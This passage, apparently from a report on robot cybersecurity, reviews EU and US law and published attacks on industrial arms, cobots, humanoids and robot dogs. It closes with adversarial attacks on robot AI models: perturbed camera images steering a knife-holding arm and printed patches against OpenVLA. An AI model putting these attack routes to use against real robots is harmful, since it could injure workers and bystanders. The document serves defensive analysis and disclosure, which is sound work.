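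Several laws, which take effect at different times, are relevant to an attack on a robot. Machinery law covers machine safety, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products, and the Radio Equipment Directive sets security rules for wireless devices. The Product Liability Directive determines who compensates an injured person.

| Law | Duty that relates to attacks | Position on 6 December 2026 |
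|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Controls must withstand external influences, with no explicit mention of attacks | In force, until the Machinery Regulation replaces it |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Controls must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts, with protection and records for critical software | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Radio Equipment Directive, security rules | Internet-connected radio equipment must not harm networks, and some must protect personal data or prevent fraud | In force since 1 August 2025 |
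| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Secure design, updates and handling of vulnerabilities | Apply from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | Compensation for harm from defective products, including insecure ones | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

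#### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets out its safety requirements in Annex III. Two of them bear directly on attacks.

Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires manufacturers to ensure that connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not create a hazardous situation. They must identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The same applies to hardware that carries relevant signals. The machine must be able to show which safety-relevant software is installed, and must collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software or its configuration.

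Point (a) of section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. Point (f) requires the machine to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must be available for five years after each upload so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity if an authority asks.

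In the welding cell, these requirements would cover the stored payload and the scanner's protective field. The manufacturer or integrator would have to identify both as critical data, protect them and record changes to them. A CRC would hardly be enough, since the data must also be protected against intentional corruption. The record would also help with the poor accountability for program changes that Quarta and colleagues found.

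The duties apply to new machinery. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that machinery placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the old Directive. A cell therefore needs a log under section 1.2.1 only if the integrator supplies it on or after that date. A company that later substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, can legally become its manufacturer and take on the duties for the part it affects.

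The date has caused confusion. A comparison of the original and corrected texts by IBF Solutions shows that it was changed from 14 January 2027 to 20 January. In January 2026, industry associations asked for section 1.1.9 and point (f) of section 1.2.1 to apply only from 11 December 2027, together with the Cyber Resilience Act. They argued that the requirements were unclear, that standards were missing and that companies would have to do compliance work twice, which would be especially expensive for small manufacturers.

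The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed the request. According to IBF Solutions, it argued that hazards from remote access were not new, and that companies that had done nothing since learning of the new requirements would not use extra time either. The first argument is stronger, because attacks on industrial controllers were publicly known long before 2023. The second seems unfair to small firms that were waiting for a usable standard.

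EUROGIP, a French body that follows European rules on occupational risks, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Regulation starts to apply, in an article about the 2026 changes to EU rules on AI. Industry's request for a delay does not change that date, so manufacturers should plan for it unless an amendment in the Official Journal sets a later one. The requested delay would not have covered point (a), on withstanding malicious attempts.

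Compliance with ISO 10218:2025 does not by itself show that a robot meets sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the new EU requirements. Europe has adopted the standard as EN ISO 10218, and the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), has an annex that links its clauses to the old Machinery Directive. That Directive has no section on corruption, so the annex cannot support a presumption of conformity with one. KAN noted that the drafts did not support some of the new requirements, including those on the cybersecurity of hardware and on self-developing AI in safety functions. A manufacturer can still start from the standard's threat assessment, but has to check compliance with the two sections separately.

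#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which includes almost any modern robot controller. Manufacturers must protect the confidentiality of data, the integrity of programs and settings, and the availability of essential functions, whether or not a failure could injure someone. The Act therefore covers the theft of a welding program and an attack on a cell with no one in it, which ISO 10218 does not.

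From 11 December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also list each product's software components and provide security updates during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. These updates fill a gap that ISO 10218 leaves after handover, although a robot may easily work for longer than five years. An integrator who sells a complete cell under its own name may count as the manufacturer. For a product made to one business customer's order, the manufacturer and customer can agree on different terms for secure default settings and free updates.

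Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to the authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, but the final report is then due a month after the 72-hour notification.

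This duty also covers products that manufacturers sold before the Act applied. If attackers begin to exploit a flaw in a robot controller from 2019, the manufacturer must report it, even though the Act's design rules never applied to the controller. The manufacturer does not have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main duties, including reporting.

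The EU's security rules under the Radio Equipment Directive have applied to internet-connected radio equipment, including robots that connect wirelessly to the internet, since August 2025. The rules cover networks, privacy and fraud rather than injury, but the measures they lead to, such as better passwords, may also make it harder for an attacker to take over a robot's movements.

#### The Product Liability Directive

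Directive (EU) 2024/2853 is different because it governs what happens after somebody is harmed. EU countries had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to products placed on the market up to that date.

The new Directive treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. If an injured operator shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. A failure to protect the robot's speed limit against corruption could be important in such a case.

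Manufacturers cannot escape liability merely because an attacker contributed to the harm. They can also be liable when a product is defective because it lacks a security update that was within their control. This gives them a financial reason to keep issuing updates, though users who ignore an available update may weaken their own claims.

The Directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It excludes property that people use only for professional purposes. If a compromised arm crushes an operator's hand and damages a machine tool, the operator can claim under the Directive, but the company has to recover the machine's value through its contract, its insurance or other law. If the sabotaged welds fail years later and injure a driver, the driver could claim against the carmaker, because a car with weak welds is a defective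 product whoever weakened them.

EU rules on artificial intelligence may add duties for some robots. Lawmakers provisionally agreed in 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk AI built into products until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### The United States

A3, the automation trade association, publishes the American version of the standard as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Its members worked with experts from other countries for nearly eight years to revise ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The testing company Intertek explains that the American version combines both parts of ISO 10218 in one document and makes no national changes. Its security clauses therefore have the same limits as the international ones.

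R15.06 is a voluntary standard. OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety, has no regulation specifically for robots. It can penalise an employer for leaving machinery unguarded or for breaching the general duty clause, which requires workplaces to be free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A widely used standard can help show that an industry recognised a hazard. After an attack, OSHA could use R15.06's security clauses in this way, but it is unclear whether a court would accept a changed safety setting as a recognised hazard when no attack is publicly known to have injured anyone.

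The general duty clause also applies to employers, not manufacturers. US federal law has no general counterpart to the Cyber Resilience Act for industrial robots, so an American factory that wants five years of security updates should require them in the purchase contract. The factory may still benefit from the European law, because a manufacturer that must update a controller for EU customers has little reason to withhold the same updates elsewhere.

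### Robots outside the scope of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 applies to industrial environments, including factories, laboratories, warehouses and pharmaceutical plants. It excludes consumer products, medical and healthcare robots, service robots in places open to the public, and military and police robots. It also excludes hazards that arise when the public or adults who do not work there have access. The standard does not cover an arm that serves coffee in a shopping centre, even if it covers the same model packing boxes in a warehouse. It also does not cover the hazards that arise when a factory lets visitors walk up to a robot cell on an open day.

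ISO 13482 is the main standard for the service robots that ISO 10218 excludes. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as household helpers, wearable devices that assist movement, and machines that carry people. That edition appeared long before ISO 10218 gained its security clauses, and it does not require a comparable cyber threat assessment. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly.

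People at home are in some ways less able than factory workers to cope with an attack on a robot. They may be children, they have no training, and nobody checks the robot's settings every morning. The lack of a strong security standard for home robots therefore matters more than the exclusion of, say, underwater robots.

EU law partly addresses the security of household robots. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, authorities assessing a consumer product's safety have to consider whether it needs cybersecurity features to protect it from malicious third parties. The Cyber Resilience Act will also cover household robots. Neither law gives manufacturers a tested method for deciding which safety settings an attacker could misuse.

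Medical robots have separate rules. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because EU medical device law has its own requirements on information security, including protection against unauthorised access. In the United States, manufacturers who apply for approval of a connected medical device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A surgical robot may therefore face stricter security checks before sale than an industrial arm that can exert far more force.

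ISO 10218 covers some hazards of mobile robots, but not those from mobility. An integrator could use it for an attack that swings a robot's arm into a warehouse worker, but would need another standard for an attack that drives the whole robot into the worker. An attacker can combine the two movements, so the integrator has to assess them together.

The same division applies to industrial humanoids, which can also fall. Manufacturers have no dedicated safety standard for these machines until ISO publishes ISO 25785-1, which is still a committee draft, so they have no agreed security requirements that account for falling. They can use the threat assessment from ISO 10218, but not its usual assumption that a robot without power is safe, because a humanoid that loses power may fall.

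## What researchers have done to real robots

Researchers have taken control of industrial arms, cobots, robot dogs and humanoids. They usually got in through a network or radio connection that required no password or used one that anybody could look up. These attacks exploit flaws in ordinary software, unlike attempts to deceive the AI models that control some robots.

The tests differ greatly in what they prove. Someone who controls a robot's main computer can usually move the robot, but may not be able to change the limits the safety controller enforces. Testing such an attack on a physical robot is expensive because it can destroy the robot, so some researchers used a simulator or asked an expert what would happen.

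### The 2017 study of an ABB arm

In 2017 Quarta and colleagues published what they believed to be the first systematic analysis of attacks on industrial robots. The study is now dated, since ABB has fixed most of the flaws and ISO has added security clauses to a robot standard that had none. It is still useful because the researchers derived the attacks from what a robot must do to be safe and measured one result on a real arm.

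#### Attackers and their access

The attacker in the study wants to cause one of the losses described earlier, or to steal data.

A network attacker reaches the controller through the factory network, perhaps from an infected office computer or through a router that the robot's supplier uses for remote maintenance. A physical attacker can touch the controls, and may be an operator with the teach pendant or a contractor who can plug a laptop into the controller's network socket. The contractor can do everything a network attacker can and also reach internal parts of the controller directly. The researchers left out anyone who breaks open the control cabinet, although they needed only a screwdriver to get past the lock on theirs.

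To see how many robots an outsider could reach, researchers spent about two weeks searching two public indexes of internet-connected devices for the file-transfer services of well-known robot brands. They found 28 exposed robots. According to the index data, one ABB controller gave anonymous visitors unrestricted access, but the researchers did not connect to it for ethical reasons. They also searched for one brand of industrial router, which some robot makers resell for remote maintenance, and found 1,044 devices, many of which may have had nothing to do with robots. The researchers found a flaw in the router that let an outsider read its configuration, and the router's maker fixed it.

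The researchers learned most of what they needed from free manuals and software, so an attacker did not need inside knowledge. ABB's simulator shared most of its code with the real controller, so an attacker could look for flaws in that code without buying a robot.

#### Five classes of attack

Quarta and colleagues derived their attacks from three requirements. Accuracy means the robot reads its sensors precisely and moves within an acceptable error. Safety means the robot gives operators correct information and lets them stop it quickly. Integrity means bad control logic does not damage the robot itself. Safety engineers and security engineers each usually use "integrity" to mean something else.

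| Attack | What the attacker changes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop alteration | Settings for how the motors follow a path, data about the arm and load, speed limits | The arm overshoots or pushes too hard |
| Alteration of the state the user perceives | The pendant's display | An operator walks up to a robot that is ready to move |
| Alteration of the robot's real state | Operating mode, motor state or a stop function that runs in software | The arm switches to full speed with someone beside it |
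| Production logic tampering | The task program | The products have hidden defects |
| Calibration tampering | Data that corrects the joint sensors' readings | A joint moves erratically |

The researchers judged that the false display violates only safety, while each of the other four attacks can violate all three requirements. The requirements are therefore less helpful for telling the attacks apart than the trusted input each one falsifies. The false display is unusual because it misleads the operator, whose judgement a safety controller does not check.

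Some of these attacks may only cause the robot to stop safely. If someone alters the calibration while the arm is moving, a controller that supervises speed and position can detect the unexpected movement and stop the arm. An attacker who repeats this can halt production but would not hurt anyone.

#### The experiments

The test robot was an ABB IRB140, a six-axis arm that carries up to 6 kilograms and has to work in a cage. With its controller, cage and installation, it cost about $75,000. The researchers needed only a network connection, and no valid password, to take complete control of its main computer. This was possible because the controller contained passwords that owners could not change, accepted software without checking for a signature, and accepted all messages between its own parts without verifying them.

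In the accuracy experiment, the researchers halved the gain of the arm's first joint, which determines how strongly the motor corrects a position error. They then programmed a straight horizontal movement and recorded the tool's path, which differed from the normal path by less than 2 millimetres. The attack broke the assumption that the stored control settings are those the manufacturer chose. An error this small would be unlikely to trigger a speed, force or area limit, but it is about as large as the shift that could weaken welds in a car plant.

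In the safety experiment, the researchers changed the pendant's display to show manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. An attacker could then start a program while a technician believed it was safe to approach. The researchers did not put anyone near the arm. The pendant's emergency stop should still have worked, because it was wired to a separate safety board, made mostly of relays, that users could not reprogram. However, a technician who trusted the display might react too late to use it.

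The same attack could be worse on ABB's YuMi, a two-armed cobot that works without a cage. The IRB140 had a physical key switch for changing between manual and automatic mode. Quarta and colleagues did not have a YuMi, but they examined the software of its pendant and found evidence that a program could change the mode.

For the integrity experiment, the researchers prepared false calibration data meant to drive the joints past their mechanical limits. They did not run the experiment, because they could not afford to destroy the arm and did not have permission for tests with unpredictable results. Instead, a technician who normally operated the robot looked at the altered files and confirmed that the effect would be destructive. The researchers also examined the controller's supervision code and found only checks that an intruder could bypass. Their claim that an attacker could wreck the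 arm is therefore a well-informed but untested prediction.

ABB confirmed the flaws, patched or mitigated them, and published an advisory before the study appeared. Some were hard to remove completely without breaking the controller's startup process. ABB did not consider the weak protection of stored passwords a flaw, because it saw user accounts mainly as a way to prevent mistakes. But those accounts may not stop someone who can read the password file.

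#### The survey

Of the 20 specialists who answered the researchers' survey, 11 worked in academia, six in industry and two in both. Not everyone answered every question, so the percentages in the study often rest on 17 or 18 people:

- 5 of 18 had robot controllers that were accessible from the internet;
- 8 of 18 had controllers that were accessible over a wireless network;
- 5 of 18 did not enforce any access control policy on the robot;
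- 11 of 18 had customised the robot's safety measures;
- 2 of 17 had ever had an audit of the network that controlled their robots.

Seven respondents named physical safety among the possible consequences of an attack. Only two of the eight who considered an attack realistic had industrial experience, so people in industry were apparently less worried than academics. But one more answer would have changed any of these shares by about six percentage points, and Quarta and colleagues wrote that the results were not statistically significant. The survey shows what a few specialists thought in about 2016 and does not describe factories today.

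### Changing a cobot's safety limits

In 2017 IOActive examined the UR3, UR5 and UR10 from Universal Robots, three arms that, unlike the IRB140, usually work without a protective cage. An attacker needed a network connection to the robot but no password. IOActive combined six flaws to change the speed and joint limits, remove the virtual walls that keep the arm out of certain areas, and disable the inputs for emergency buttons and sensors.

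Ordinary network commands could move the joints but could not change any safety settings. However, those settings were in a file on the main computer, and anyone who took over that computer could replace the file. The attack disproved the assumption that only the integrator can write the safety configuration.

IOActive's written account describes a demonstration in the manufacturer's simulator, which ran the same core program as the real robot, and gives no measurements from a physical arm. The demonstration is good evidence that the robot's software had the flaws, but weaker evidence of what a real arm would have done, because a simulator has no brakes, motors or safety circuit board that might reject the new limits. The account does not show that IOActive disabled a physical cobot's emergency stop, although its description of an arm swinging wildly could give that impression.

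IOActive reported the flaws to Universal Robots in January 2017 and wrote months later that they were still unpatched. The flaws were among nearly 50 that IOActive's researchers found in more than a dozen robots. One of the researchers recalls in IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) that four of six manufacturers responded, that two of them promised fixes they never delivered, and that one flaw was patched more than a year later. In 2018 the team infected NAO and Pepper, SoftBank robots that interact with people, with demonstration ransomware that disrupted the robots' work and disabled the factory reset.

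#### Later disclosures

Alias Robotics later examined many of the same machines. It counts more than 80 flaws across firmware versions for the UR3, UR5 and UR10, about 25 in an ABB controller with an IRB140 arm, and more than 100 in mobile robots from the Danish company MiR. The firm sells this kind of testing, and its totals are a poor measure of danger because a leaked log file counts the same as a disabled stop function.

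Alias Robotics' *CVE-2020-10270* (2020) describes fixed passwords for the web page that controls MiR's robots. Past user guides contained the information needed to log in. An attacker who could reach the page could drive the robot with the manufacturer's controls, so the attack took very little skill. Alias confirmed the flaw on the MiR100 and MiR200, and the manufacturer said it might affect three other models.

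On the same day, Alias Robotics published *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), about a programmable controller from the sensor company SICK. The controller still had its default password, which allowed an attacker to disable safety features. This flaw is simpler than IOActive's combination of six and arguably more serious, because the attacker can reach the safety equipment without first taking over a separate motion computer. Even if the safety controller is fully independent, an attacker could disable its protection with a password from a manual.

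Dodds (2026) reports in *Cobots vs. Hackers* that researchers at the University of Waterloo recorded encrypted traffic between a Kinova Gen3 arm and its controller and used the timing of the traffic to identify the arm's actions with 97% accuracy. The attack compromised confidentiality, but it violated no safety requirement and did not reveal the robot's program. Martin Olesen of Universal Robots objected that it could only distinguish between a small number of movements that the researchers already knew, whereas a factory robot performs many overlapping steps with different loads. This objection is fair, and an attacker who can record the traffic could probably do something more useful.

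### The 2026 flaw in Universal Robots' software

In May 2026 Universal Robots' advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed another serious flaw, this time in PolyScope 5, the software that runs the company's arms and their pendants. An attacker can run commands on the robot's operating system without a password, but only if the owner has enabled a service called the Dashboard Server and the attacker can reach it over the network.

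Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw. Owners who cannot update immediately can switch the service off if they do not use it, or restrict it to trusted computers. Universal Robots says its robots are not meant to be directly accessible from the internet and that company firewalls normally prevent this. But Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty, who found the flaw, argues in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that getting into a factory network may not be difficult, and that many such networks have no internal barriers. An intruder could then take over a whole fleet of cobots and the equipment attached to them.

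CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published its own notice, *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), three days after the manufacturer's. At the time, CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

#### Does the flaw reach the safety controller?

Neither advisory mentions the safety controller. Universal Robots wrote that an attack leads to "compromise of the controller", which may mean only the computer that runs programs and plans motion. The severity score that CISA links to is based on no effect on any other system, but it is unclear whether the safety controller counts as another system. Mens warned that control of a single cobot "may pose hazards to humans" but did not explain whether this would involve changed safety limits.

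In August, Olesen, head of software product management at Universal Robots, told Dodds that cobots have independent safety functions that should keep protective stops and limits on speed and force in place "even if the main application controller is compromised". Olesen concluded that fears of hackers ordering cobots to strike workers were not warranted today. Olesen works for a company with an interest in the answer, and was speaking about cobots in general rather than describing a test of this flaw.

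A separate processor may enforce a speed limit independently of the main computer but still accept new limits from it. An intruder who controlled the main computer could then choose the limit. IOActive's simulated attack in 2017 worked this way. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to take over the main computer of a physical arm, try to raise a limit, restart the robot and measure its speed with a separate instrument.

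Neither the advisories nor Olesen's statement describes such a test, so it remains unproven that CVE-2026-8153 lets an attacker change safety limits. An integrator should still plan for an intruder who can command any movement within the existing limits. Such movements may be enough to damage a machine tool or, if the gripper holds a blade, to wound someone.

Universal Robots is preparing its newer software, PolyScope X, for security level 1 under IEC 62443 by 2027, one level below what the drafts of ISO 10218-1 treated as adequate for safety settings. The target may cover different components from those the drafts addressed, so a buyer should ask which level applies to the safety configuration.

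### Walking robots

A fixed arm normally works in a known area, and an integrator decides what may connect to it. Humanoids and robot dogs move around with their wireless connections, so an attacker may only need to be nearby.

#### The Unitree G1

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take full control of the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range but did not have to pair with the robot or know a password. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby, and Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any customer who asked, without checking who owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate routes to full control, only one of which starts over Bluetooth.

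The attack gave Laflamme control of the computer that runs the G1's movement, cameras and speakers, so commands to the robot could no longer be assumed to come from its owner. Measuring how hard a hijacked G1 can hit someone, or how it falls, would take a separate experiment. The risk to bystanders is still plausible, because a humanoid has to move its legs and arms with considerable force just to walk and stay upright.

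Laflamme also found that one hacked G1 could attack another in range. If this also worked in a warehouse, a single infected robot could spread the attack from robot to robot without any connection to the building's network. Laflamme tested it on only two robots in one room, so how fast and how far it would spread in practice is unknown.

Unitree fixed its cloud service in July, before publication, and paid Laflamme $6,700 in rewards. On 1 September it released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not verified this. Owners of robots running version 1.5.2 or older should install the update, although the cloud fix already blocks part of the attack.

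Earlier in the year, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two takeovers of Unitree's Go2 robot dog. Laflamme and another researcher bought the robot themselves and worked on it for a week. One attack sent messages to the robot without logging in, and the other altered data in the phone app that controls it. Both gave full control of the robot's computer. The researchers made the takeover last by setting their program to run whenever someone pressed a certain button on the handheld controller.

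#### The Ghost Robotics Vision 60

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has published an advisory on three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could use its administration page without logging in. They could watch through its cameras, steer it, change its sensors and send commands, including the emergency stop.

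An attacker could cause harm by triggering an emergency stop, even though it is meant to keep people safe. A legged robot on a staircase may fall on whoever is below if the stop cuts the power to its legs. If the stop also shuts down the robot's cameras, an intruder could choose when a guard who relies on them loses the view.

Another of the flaws could be more dangerous, because it let someone on the local network cut off the real operator and prevent them from taking back control. The operator could then see the robot heading towards a person and have no working command to stop it. It is unclear from the published description whether this also blocks an emergency stop, which would depend on whether the stop signal uses the same connection. A stop button on the robot's body would help only if somebody could safely reach it.

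The remaining flaw let a modified app join the real operator's session unnoticed. Together, the three flaws meant that the robot could obey someone other than its operator and that the operator could be unable to regain control. INCIBE reported no fix. The advisory names the researchers who found the flaws but does not link the flaws to any real attack or injury.

### One weakness in many robots

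Robots of the same model often share software and sometimes passwords, so an attacker who studies one robot may gain access to hundreds. In a 2026 article, IOActive describes tests with Alias Robotics on a robot lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton that assists the wearer's legs. The researchers gave an AI agent the name of each product and access to it, but no documentation. People guided the agent and stepped in when its work reached the manufacturers' cloud systems. The agent found 38 flaws, 16 of them critical.

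All the lawnmowers used the same login for the manufacturer's message server. Starting from one machine, the agent found 267 connected lawnmowers and confirmed that it could command any of them. The exoskeleton accepted 177 Bluetooth commands without authentication from up to 70 metres away, including commands for its motors. By attacking those motors, someone could change the force on the wearer's body, which only the wearer's own device is supposed to control. IOActive does not report measuring the effects on a wearer.

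The exoskeleton's manufacturer, Hypershell, replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports. Shark, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, handled a similar problem better. A researcher found that anyone with the digital certificate from one vacuum could command others in the same cloud region, and demonstrated this on two machines he owned. The company fixed the fault centrally in July 2026, so customers did not have to install anything.

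IOActive concludes that a lack of expertise no longer keeps people from attacking robots. Both firms sell security services and Alias built the agent, but the result is consistent with how AI has been improving at finding software flaws. It also matters for industrial robots, because plants have often relied on few outsiders understanding their old equipment.

### What a database of flaws can measure

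On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. The security company VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the group assessed 1,134 records for its first analysis, using data up to 16 November, and that 255 of them were specific to robots.

| Property of the flaw | Robot records | Share |
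|---|---|---|
| An attacker can use it over a network with no login and no action by a user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| The group found confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| The group judged that it could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The database lists only flaws that somebody has found and publicly disclosed. It is therefore more likely to include robots that researchers can afford, such as the Go2, and robots whose manufacturers cooperate with researchers. A robot with no records may be secure, or nobody may have examined it. A single thorough test can also add dozens of records for one product, as Alias Robotics' totals suggest.

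A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose researchers find 80 flaws in one robot model and one flaw in each of nine others. If an attacker can use all 80 over a network without logging in, but none of the other nine, then about 90% of the flaws in the database are open to such attacks, even though only one of the ten models is exposed. The real share of robots at risk would also depend on how many of each model people own and how they connect them.

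The database counts flaws, so the 65.5% is not the share of robots that an attacker can take over, let alone the share that anyone has attacked. For example, the PolyScope 5 flaw needs no login, but an attacker can't use it on an arm with the Dashboard Server switched off. Calculating a rate of attack would require a count of incidents among a known number of robots over a known period.

Multiplying the shares also wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how many flaws would let a stranger hurt someone over a network. The 167 network flaws and 81 safety flaws add up to 248, which is less than the total of 255, so the number that belong to both groups could be anywhere from 0 to 81. The group also stresses that the safety figure is its own judgement about possible effects, not a count of proven attacks.

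The figure for fixes is the most useful to a buyer, but it also needs careful interpretation. The other 128 records lack confirmed evidence of a fix, though some of those flaws may have been fixed. The group found evidence of a fix for 90% of the AI software records in the same database, so robot manufacturers appear to be slower to repair flaws or worse at documenting repairs. Even a confirmed fix protects only the robots whose owners have installed it, and a factory may delay installation for months to avoid stopping production.

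## Attacks through a robot's AI models

Most of the attacks in the previous section began with a software flaw or a known password. If a robot chooses its actions with an AI model, an attacker can also change the information the model works from. An altered camera image, a sign on a wall, a spoken sentence or a set of poisoned training examples may be enough to make the model choose a harmful action. The controller then carries out that action because it is built to follow the model's commands.

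### Planning models and vision-language-action models

A planning model, usually a large language model, turns a request into a list of steps. In DeGeurin's example, a request to cut an apple becomes six steps, including finding the apple, putting it on the cutting board and picking up the knife. Other software then works out the movements for each step.

A vision-language-action model works at a lower level. It takes the latest camera image and an instruction in words, calculates the next small movement, and repeats this with the next image. The output may be only four numbers, three for how far the gripper should move in each direction and one for whether it should be open or closed.

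Some robots use one model to plan tasks and a vision-language-action model to control movement. A person or a program can check the plan before the robot moves, but the vision-language-action model can still produce a harmful movement while the robot is following a safe plan.

### Altered camera images

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, tested whether altered camera images could make a robot arm break safety rules. Many earlier studies had counted any failed task as a successful attack, even though a robot that merely stalls may endanger nobody. Huang and colleagues instead counted three classes of violation:

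- critical, where a dangerous tool such as a knife comes closer to a person than a set distance;
- dangerous, where the gripper or an object moves faster than a set speed, or the gripper lets go at the wrong time;
- risky, where the robot touches something it should not, such as a wall or another machine.

These classes are based loosely on ISO/TS 15066. Its speed and separation monitoring uses a distance that depends on how fast the person and the robot are moving, whereas the dangerous class uses a fixed speed. The risky class mostly concerns equipment, which ISO/TS 15066 was not written to protect. The classes still improve on counting failed tasks, because they describe physical events that a safety engineer can measure.

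#### How the attack works

The attacker alters the images after they enter the camera and before they reach the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could do this through malicious hardware in the camera, in the robot's memory, or on the network connection to a cloud server that runs the model. The main form of the attack also requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has a copy of the model with all its internal parameters.

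For each image, the attacker's software calculates the movement the robot's model would normally choose. A second neural network then selects a change to that movement that would lead to a violation. Finally, the software slightly alters the pixels so that the robot's model outputs something close to the changed movement.

The second network is necessary because the harmful direction changes as the arm and the person move. When the researchers pushed the arm in random directions instead, the success rate fell from 50% to 10%. Pushing it in a fixed direction towards the person gave a success rate of 30%.

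#### Results in simulation

The researchers built nine simulated scenarios with a Franka Panda arm and two cameras, and produced about 2,400 sequences of images and movements. They attacked two small models, ACT and Baku, 20 times in each scenario. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a violation.

| Class | Task | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cut an apple with a knife | 70% | 50% |
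| Critical | Open canned food | 80% | 30% |
| Critical | Open a box with scissors | 100% | 100% |
| Dangerous | Place a cup on a plate | 10% | 20% |
| Dangerous | Put a fork near a plate | 100% | 50% |
| Dangerous | Put an apple on a plate | 70% | 60% |
| Risky | Put a sponge in the sink | 80% | 100% |
| Risky | Pour wine into a cup | 30% | 10% |
| Risky | Take coffee | 50% | 30% |

Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 52% for critical violations, 67% for dangerous ones and 50% for risky ones. However, their figures for individual tasks average 72%, 52% and 50% respectively, so the reported averages for critical and dangerous violations should be treated with caution. Success also varied widely between tasks, from 2 of 20 runs to all 20.

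ACT's path under attack almost overlapped its normal path, yet half of its runs ended in a violation. A monitor that checks only for jerky or unusual movements would probably miss many of these violations. Baku strayed much further from its normal path. The researchers attribute this to the way it scales its outputs, which can magnify a small error. In one scenario, the attack on Baku worked every time even when only about one image in three was altered.

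The attack succeeded 50% of the time when the researchers had access to ACT's parameters (white-box) and 10% of the time when they did not (black-box). For the black-box attack, they trained a substitute model, used it to prepare the altered images, and then used those images against ACT.

#### The knife test on a real arm

For a physical test, the researchers trained ACT to cut an apple with a UR3 arm on a mobile base. They applied the attack to recorded sequences and replayed the results on the arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. With so few trials, this result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Replaying a recording is also easier than a live attack, in which the attacker would have to alter each new image before the model used it.

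Huang and colleagues do not report any active certified safety function. They used the distance and speed limits to score the attack and describe nothing that would have stopped the arm at those limits. The UR3 has its own speed and force limits, but the researchers do not give the settings for these or mention a separate device for detecting people. Their results measure how often the model chose an unsafe movement, and a properly protected robot might have stopped before completing it.

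### Printed patches and misleading objects

A printed patch is more practical than altering images inside the robot, because the attacker only has to place it in the camera's view. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes patches designed to look like natural pictures and tests them on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model whose parameters are public. The patches succeeded in every simulated test when the attacker had white-box access. With black-box access, the success rate was 86.0% for simulated patches and 79.3% in the physical-patch setting.

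These rates include ordinary failures. By the same measure, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% of the time with a harmless one. In the physical setting, the failure rate was therefore about 40 percentage points higher with the designed patch than with a harmless one.

The researchers also tried a printed patch on a real Franka arm that was meant to put a slice of bread in a basket. When they put the patch in view, the arm moved as they had planned and then stayed still. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and went wrong again when they put it back. This is stronger evidence than the replayed knife test because the real arm responded to a real object while it was working. However, the arm stalled, so the test demonstrates lost production more directly than injury.

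*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses whole objects, instead of flat patches, designed to make a robot's grasp fail. It evaluates them on two models, Pi0 and RDT, across 13 tasks. The method does not need the models' internal calculations.

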